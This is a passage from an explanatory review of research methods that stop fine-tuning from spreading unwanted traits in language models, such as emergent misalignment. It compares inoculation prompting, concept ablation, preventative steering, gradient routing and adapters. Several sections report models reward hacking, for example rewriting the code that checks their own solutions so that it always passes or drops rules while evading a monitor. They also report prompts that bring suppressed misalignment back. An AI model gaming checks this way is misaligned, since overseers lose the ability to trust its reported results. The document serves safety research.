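Written reasoning also reduced the effect. After ordinary training on another model's answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 18.4% of the time. The rate fell to 3.1% when the training data included reasoning that explained why the wrong answer was appropriate. Much of this drop may have had another cause, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the empty tags.

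These two factors may help explain why inoculation has worked well in commercial training. Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers and does its reasoning before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues also point out that reward hacking is less closely associated with malice than insecure code, so there may have been less to explain away. Their experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so the explanation still needs to be tested in full reinforcement learning.

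Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested which prompts bring a suppressed trait back. They inoculated 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models against five kinds of bad advice. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt, but up to 48.1% of the time with one. The 48.1% came from a prompt that asked for malice, so some of it may be ordinary instruction-following. Less direct prompts also raised the rate.

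Kwon and colleagues compared two ways to predict how often a prompt would make the trait return. The first was the similarity between the prompt's text and the inoculation prompt, computed with a separate language model. The second was the similarity between the fine-tuned model's activations just before it answered and its average activations on the inoculated training examples. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with how often the trait returned.

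| Trait and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity was useless for capital letters, perhaps because a prompt that forbids capitals can closely resemble one that demands them. The linear example suggests why activations do better. If a new prompt activates the instruction's feature at half strength, it recovers half of the 0.32 that training attached to that feature, whatever its wording. Kwon and colleagues' evidence is only correlational, though, because they did not change the activations to see whether the trait followed. They also chose the network layer with the highest correlation and tested only one family of models.

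A developer could use this measure to screen prompts without reading thousands of answers. It requires access to the model's activations and knowledge of the inoculated training data, which an outside tester may not have.

### Adding a few clean examples

Ordinary inoculation puts the instruction before every example, so the model never sees the right behaviour without the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) combines inoculation with a small number of separating cases. In its method, *stratified inoculation prompting*, 5% of the examples are clean, meaning they show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The researchers repeated the clean examples until they filled a quarter of the training positions, and put varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait before them. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

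In the linear example, a clean training example without the instruction requires a score of 0. Training can achieve this only by removing the trait from conversations in general and tying it entirely to the instruction. The experimental results are consistent with this. In all six combinations of model and trait, models showed the unwanted trait less often than they did after ordinary inoculation when given prompts that did not request it. They also kept more of the wanted trait on average, but they still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt requested it.

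The clean examples alone don't explain the improvement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them just as often but put the inoculation prompt before them, the results were worse. The clean examples also had to show the wanted trait. In a test where French was the wanted trait and capitals the unwanted one, the model used little more French than before fine-tuning when the clean answers had neither trait.

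If examples with the unwanted trait end up in the clean set, the trait leaks into ordinary behaviour much more, whereas putting the inoculation prompt before examples that were actually clean does little harm. Developers should therefore include in the clean set only examples they are sure are clean, even if that leaves very few. Repetition still reduced leakage when clean examples made up only 1% of the data.

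Africa and Holmes tried to keep users from triggering the remaining trait by using a label that users cannot type. They added a new token (a unit of text in the model's vocabulary) and trained only that token, on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They used it as the entire inoculation prompt, mixed in clean examples, and removed it from the vocabulary before deployment. On their main tasks, typing the usual English instruction produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, but at most 8% with the new token.

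The trait was still there. Assuming an attacker with full access to the weights, Africa and Holmes used an automated search and found prompts that largely restored it in Gemma and partly in OLMo, but not in Qwen. The approach also failed on some traits. For example, Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers in 27.4% of cases with the new token, compared with 29.8% with no inoculation and 17.7% with stratified inoculation in plain English.

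### Inoculation before fine-tuning

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in this section by training on documents that give meaning to a new token, which starts with none. The documents describe a "quarantine" mode, marked by the token, in which AI systems may behave badly so that researchers can study them. Outside this mode, the systems in the documents behave well.

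O'Brien and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of such documents, mixed with the same amount of ordinary pretraining text. After general conversational training, they fine-tuned it on risky advice about money, health and extreme sports, with a system prompt that put the model in quarantine mode. Some versions of the data also had a harmless trait, such as answers in German or in the style of Shakespeare. They wanted the model to keep the harmless trait outside quarantine mode, but not the risky advice.

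On new requests for advice, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model without the documents. On broader tests, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. The harmless styles carried over to ordinary conversations, some more than others. A model that received the same system prompts without the midtraining did no better than the untreated one, so the wording of the prompts does not explain the improvement.

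The meaning of the documents explains only part of the reduction in misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote documents in which the special mode made an AI system talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. On average, these documents reduced misalignment by about 9 percentage points on advice and 13 on the broader tests. Documents about unsafe behaviour reduced it by 31.5 and 20 points. Perhaps any document about a special mode makes it easier for a model to confine what it learns to that mode.

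Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than midtraining on requests for advice and about equally well on the broader tests. Midtraining had an advantage in one reinforcement learning experiment, where the model earned reward only for dangerous advice. Midtraining on the widest mix of documents kept misalignment low outside quarantine in every training run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the model also earned reward for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. The midtrained models then became more misaligned whenever a question came with such instructions, so they had partly tied the bad behaviour to the format.

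Quarantine also did not fully confine misalignment to prompts with the new token. O'Brien and colleagues left out the token and added a short phrase to the ordinary system prompt suggesting that the model was in a special mode. Misalignment on advice rose from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51, depending on the phrase. The same prompts had almost no effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice. As with ordinary inoculation, the model had learned to respond to more contexts than its designers intended.

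More documents did not reliably help. Misalignment on advice was lowest with 300 million tokens, at 0.26 in a repeated run, and rose to 0.38 with 1.8 billion. This may be because models often learn a described behaviour better than the condition attached to it, so they begin to learn the misbehaviour itself when trained on a very large number of documents about misbehaving AI systems. The settings that worked for the 120-billion-parameter model did not work consistently for a smaller model in the same family, and gave mixed results for a larger one.

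### Someone has to name the features

Inoculation prompts and explanatory documents both require someone who can describe the relevant feature. Someone who wants a model to keep capitals and lose Spanish has to notice that the answers are in Spanish. Someone who wants a model to generalise from cheese to affordability has to recognise affordability as one explanation and prefer it to the others. The previous section's methods sometimes need less. DivDis, for instance, can find two rules that fit the data before anyone has thought of either.

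An inexact description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues put a trigger in some training requests so that the model would learn to be misaligned only when the trigger was present. An inoculation prompt that mentioned "an unusual token", without identifying it, made the trigger largely ineffective. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, documents about deception or misuse reduced misalignment after training on risky advice. A developer who can name the general kind of problem may therefore get much of the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the developers in their experiments also knew which stage of training contained the bad data, which real developers may not know.

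Some features are much harder to anticipate. Someone reading the lists of numbers would have had no reason to warn against a preference for owls, and nobody had thought of colour channels in the experiments with lines and gems. When people's judgements supply the reward, developers would have to describe where those judgements go wrong, and if they knew that, they could correct many of the labels instead.

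## Settling the choice by intervening on the model's internals

A prompt or a document affects training only as far as the model understands and follows it. Researchers can also act directly on the activations and weights that training changes, which lets them leave the training data unchanged even if two features coincide in every example. To do this, they need access to the model's internals and, usually, some way to find the unwanted concept there.

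### Concept ablation fine-tuning

In *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced a way to stop a model from using a chosen concept while it learns a task. They later named it *concept ablation fine-tuning*.

The researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that carry the unwanted concept. One way is to fine-tune a copy of the model as usual, subtract the original model's activations from the copy's on the same text, and find the directions along which the differences vary most. Another is to take directions from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. A person then reads the passages that activate each direction most strongly and decides which directions represent the unwanted concept. The researchers then fine-tune the original model, removing those directions from its activations at every step.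 After training, they run the model without removing the directions.

The removal is a projection. If *q* is an unwanted direction of length 1, the activation *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* − (*q* · *h*)*q*.

For several directions, the formula is *h*′ = *h* − *QQ*<sup>T</sup>*h*, where the columns of *Q* have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

Suppose a network represents colour along *q* = (0.6, 0.8) and shape at right angles to it, along (0.8, −0.6). A red cross has a colour strength of 2 and a shape strength of 1, so its activation is *h* = (2, 1). Then *q* · *h* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the projection subtracts (1.2, 1.6), leaving only the shape component, (0.8, −0.6). All the credit in gradient descent now goes to shape, whereas without the projection 0.8 of it would go to colour. Removing the projection after training restores the colour signal, but the model has learned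 no response to it.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to intervene during training rather than afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on bad medical advice, which made 2.7% of its answers to general questions misaligned. Removing one direction only while running the finished model reduced this to 0.3%, but the model then engaged with just 33% of medical questions, and its score for following the style of the training data fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. Removing the direction during fine-tuning reduced misalignment only to 1.3%, but the style score rose to 2.85.

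### Cues present in every training example

Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in which a misleading cue was present throughout the fine-tuning data. In the first, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, but the pronoun's gender always matched a stereotype about the person's profession. In the second, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sport and sentiment, and the model had to learn to answer one and ignore the other. The answers to the two questions always agreed in training, so the data were consistent with answering either one.

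With ordinary fine-tuning, the models relied on gender in the first task and usually generalised wrongly in the second. The test data reversed the misleading link, so a model that relied on that link would get almost everything wrong. Ablation raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. In the 2025 experiments, Casademunt and colleagues eliminated the gender cue completely, but their method succeeded in only 10 of 16 versions of the double-question task. One difficult pair combined a question about subject-verb agreement with one about pronouns. The researchers struggled to find directions specific to one of the two grammatical topics.

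The third task was writing insecure code, and training on it can cause emergent misalignment. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) reports a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers without changing the data or reducing performance on the training task. When the directions came from activation differences, the reduction was eighteenfold for a Qwen model and sixfold for a Mistral model. Models trained on fewer insecure examples were much more misaligned at the same level of coding skill, so the method did more than limit how much the model learned.

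Concept ablation appears to lose some of the performance that ordinary fine-tuning adds. In a comparison by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, the original model scored 39.9 on writing insecure code, and an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 93.9. Concept ablation scored 84.8 with directions from activation differences and 87.3 with a sparse autoencoder, so it kept roughly 83% and 88% of the gain. The ablation figures seem to come from the original experiments, so small differences in set-up could account for part of the gap.

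### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed almost the opposite intervention in 2025. *Preventative steering* adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. The activation becomes

*h*′ = *h* + *εv*,

where *ε* sets the strength and *v* is a *persona vector*. To compute *v*, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations of the second set of answers from those of the first. They need to be able to describe the trait, and it helps if a prompt can produce it.

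Like an inoculation prompt, the vector leaves the model less of the trait to learn. A strong vector can also overshoot. If the training data requires a trait score of 1 and the vector supplies 1.5, training has to push the weights' contribution to −0.5, which should leave the model with less of the trait than it had before training.

In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues found evidence of this overshoot. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. A small dose of the vector made these answers easier for the model to predict, but the doses that protected the model best made them harder to predict. Larger doses also reversed the training signal along the trait's direction. When an already malicious model was trained further on malicious answers, adding the vector left its malice score 61 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than training without it. When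 a set of three inoculation prompts was used instead of the vector, the difference was only 0.7 points.

Steering also suppressed wanted traits. When the malicious answers were also in capital letters, steering reduced the malice score from 91.9 to 37.5, but it reduced the use of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering suppressed both almost completely. Steering also did little to prevent hallucination, lowering that score only from 99.3 to 86.0. The vector had reversed the training signal along the hallucination direction as intended, so the reversal does not guarantee protection.

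### Gradient routing

Another approach is to control where a model stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the gradients from chosen examples update only chosen parts of a network, though all parts still contribute to the output. After training, the researchers can delete the chosen parts.

These methods need labels for only some of the unwanted examples. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the part of the network assigned to the unwanted behaviour *absorbs* related learning. Once that part can produce the behaviour, it also reduces the error on unlabelled examples of it, so less error remains to train the rest of the network, as in blocking. When they routed the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model's activations, that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

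One experiment by Cloud and colleagues resembles the problem of a fallible evaluator. An agent moved around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and the designers wanted it to go to the diamond. They could check which object it had reached only on some squares, and the agent could see which squares those were. With an ordinary reward, it learned to avoid ghosts that the designers could check and to seek nearby ghosts that they could not. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the checked episodes to separate "diamond" and "ghost" modules, then used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares open to checking, this worked about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

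*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and its answer included the code that would check its solution. A monitor detected when the model replaced the check with one that always passed, but missed subtler tricks. Penalising the detected tricks eliminated them, but the model then removed one of the rules from the check in about 26% of its answers.

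Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons to the model, one of them removable. Answers flagged by the monitor updated only the removable set, while other answers updated both. The reward did not depend on the monitor, so evading the monitor earned no extra reward. After the researchers deleted the removable set, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they trained without this routing of updates, deleting the same neurons left hacking at about 22%. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering both reduced hacking less than routing did. But when only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as routing.

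Gradient routing can harm a model's general performance or require extra training. Cloud and colleagues removed knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters, but this also made it much worse at ordinary text until they retrained it briefly. A later variant in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. In models of 8 to 64 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as size increased. Ward and colleagues needed a second training task, with no opportunity to hack, to keep the model working well without its removable neurons.

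This method has a more basic problem when the two features always coincide. If every training example is a red cross, routing the red examples to a removable part of the model also sends everything about crosses there. The method needs some examples in which the unwanted feature is absent, or appears without the wanted one.

### Inoculation adapters

*Inoculation Adapters*, a 2026 paper by Riché, Tan and colleagues, replaces the inoculation prompt with a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The researchers first train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and attach it to the model while they train a second adapter on the ambiguous data, and they deploy only the second adapter.

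The method therefore needs data that separates the traits, typically about 5,000 examples. These can be on a different subject from the main data. In six comparisons, examples from an unrelated source suppressed the trait about as well as examples built from the same prompts as the main data. Adapters with random weights did not suppress it.

An inoculation adapter can supply a trait that a prompt cannot. In one test, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on French answers that were all written in a letter-shifting cipher, wanting it to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. An inoculation prompt failed because the model could not write the cipher on request. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably acquiring the cipher, even though the fine-tuning data contained no ordinary French words.

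Across nine set-ups and five model families, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Versions with learned gates, which weaken the adapter on some inputs, kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The basic version also left fewer and weaker cues that could revive an unwanted trait, perhaps because the adapter is no longer there to trigger the trait.

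Concept ablation performed worse than the adapters on average. But the researchers took the directions to ablate from the inoculation adapter and used a language model to select them, so this was not an exact test of the original method. The confidence intervals were also wide, so the size of the adapters' advantage is unclear.

### When the concepts share a direction

Concept ablation works perfectly in the example above because the colour and shape directions are at right angles and the researchers know the colour direction exactly. The table shows results as these conditions vary. Colour still has strength 2 and shape strength 1, and the last two columns give the trained model's scores without the projection.

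| Directions during training | Colour left | Shape left | Score for a black cross | Score for a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection, colour and shape at right angles | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Colour removed exactly, shape at right angles | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Removed direction 30° from colour, at right angles to shape | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour removed exactly, shape only 30° from colour | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
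| Colour removed exactly, shape in the same direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the removed direction is off by 30°, half the colour signal remains, which is enough for training to assign colour half the credit. If the removed direction matches colour exactly but lies close to shape's, the model can still learn the right criterion, though more slowly because only half the shape signal remains. If both features share one direction, the projection removes both, so it cannot separate them.

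Two features that always coincide in training can end up represented by a single direction, as explained earlier for image classifiers. A network trained from scratch on red crosses may therefore have no separate directions for color and shape. A language model fine-tuned on insecure code is more likely to represent malice and insecure code separately, because its pretraining text contains examples of each without the other, and the two coincide only later, in fine-tuning.

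Measurements suggest that projecting out a concept's direction often reduces the separation between examples with and without the concept, but doesn't eliminate it. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested this on 472 combinations of a concept and a language model. The separation fell by 66.3% on average, and projecting out the concept's direction did better than ten random directions in every combination. The average leaves out combinations with no reduction, including most of those for two versions of GPT-2.

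Removing a concept from a model's representations can also remove information useful for the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports that earlier work found this with several removal methods. Attempts to keep more of that information gave up the guarantee that no linear classifier could still detect the concept.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports that blocking concepts related to artefacts in the data improved the predictions of ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical notes, whereas blocking an equal number of concepts related to mortality made them worse. Useful and misleading concepts must therefore have been at least partly separate in that model.

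Persona vectors can overlap with behaviour that nobody meant to change. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, used a hallucination vector while fine-tuning three models. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the vector affected safety much more than hallucination. The success rate of attacks that asked for harmful content fell from 91.2% to 6.3%, but the hallucination score was still 70%. Fine-tuning on hallucinations had apparently weakened the model's refusals, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. A sycophancy vector made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct slightly *less* safe on the same test, with attack success rising from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result came from a single run.

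The angle between two directions does not fully predict such effects. Grant and colleagues found that a vector for malice reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while a sycophancy vector of the same strength reduced malice only from 91.7 to 81.4. The angle is the same in both cases and the vectors had similar lengths, so neither angle nor length can explain the difference.

Further training can also move a concept. In one of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' experiments on insecure code, blocking changes along a labelled misalignment direction held misaligned answers to 0.6% after one pass through the data. After two passes the rate was 3.3%, close to the 4.0% of a model trained without the block. The researchers attribute this to the model storing the persona along new directions. However, the model's score on the coding task also rose, from 78.8 to 93.6, so some of the increase in misaligned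 answers may reflect more learning. When the researchers also counted incoherent answers, the misalignment rate was still far lower with the block (9.8%) than without it (59.1%).

### Finding the right directions

The whole procedure succeeded in 10 of 16 cases on the double questions, which is the most direct evidence of how often it works. This result doesn't show how many failures came from missing directions, wrong interpretations or the model finding another way to use the concept. On insecure code, directions that Casademunt and colleagues chose by interpreting them reduced misalignment more than random directions or the most prominent ones did, so human judgement contributed something. Automated interpretation saved time but was less accurate.

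A sensible label can still be wrong, as when a direction labeled "tattoo" responded to surgical ink in skin images. A small dictionary can also mix correlated features, so it may have no clean direction to label. *Feature Hedging* traces this mixing to the training objective, which favors reconstructing several features imperfectly over reconstructing one well. An entry can also absorb the *negative* of a feature that tends to be absent when the entry's main feature is present, and a stronger penalty on the number of active entries does not correct this.

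Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried to find the direction without labels or interpretation. They fine-tune a model as usual and, for each weight matrix, take the single input direction *v* and output direction *u* that account for most of its change. They then discard that model and train again from the start. At each step they replace the gradient *G* with

*G* − (*u*<sup>T</sup>*Gv*)*uv*<sup>T</sup>.

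This leaves the original concept in place but stops training from adding to it along that direction. On insecure code, the method reduced misaligned answers to 0.0% after three passes, with a task score of 92.3.

The method assumes that the unwanted trait pushes the weights the same way in every example, while the task pushes them in many different ways. Suppose the trait's push is *a*, the task's average push is *m*, and the task has *r* equally important parts. With plenty of data, the match between the directions found and the true ones, where 1 is perfect, is at least about 1 − 2*m*/(*a*√*r*). This bound is 0.9 when *a* = 5*m* and *r* = 16. When *a* = *m* and *r* = 4, it is 0 and gives no guarantee.

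Insecure code fits this assumption fairly well because it includes many kinds of flaw. A choice between red and cross-shaped does not fit it, because either feature could push the weights consistently in one direction. The calculation also can't show which trait is unwanted. The method would block the wanted trait if that trait caused the larger and more uniform change, so a person still has to check what the method has found.
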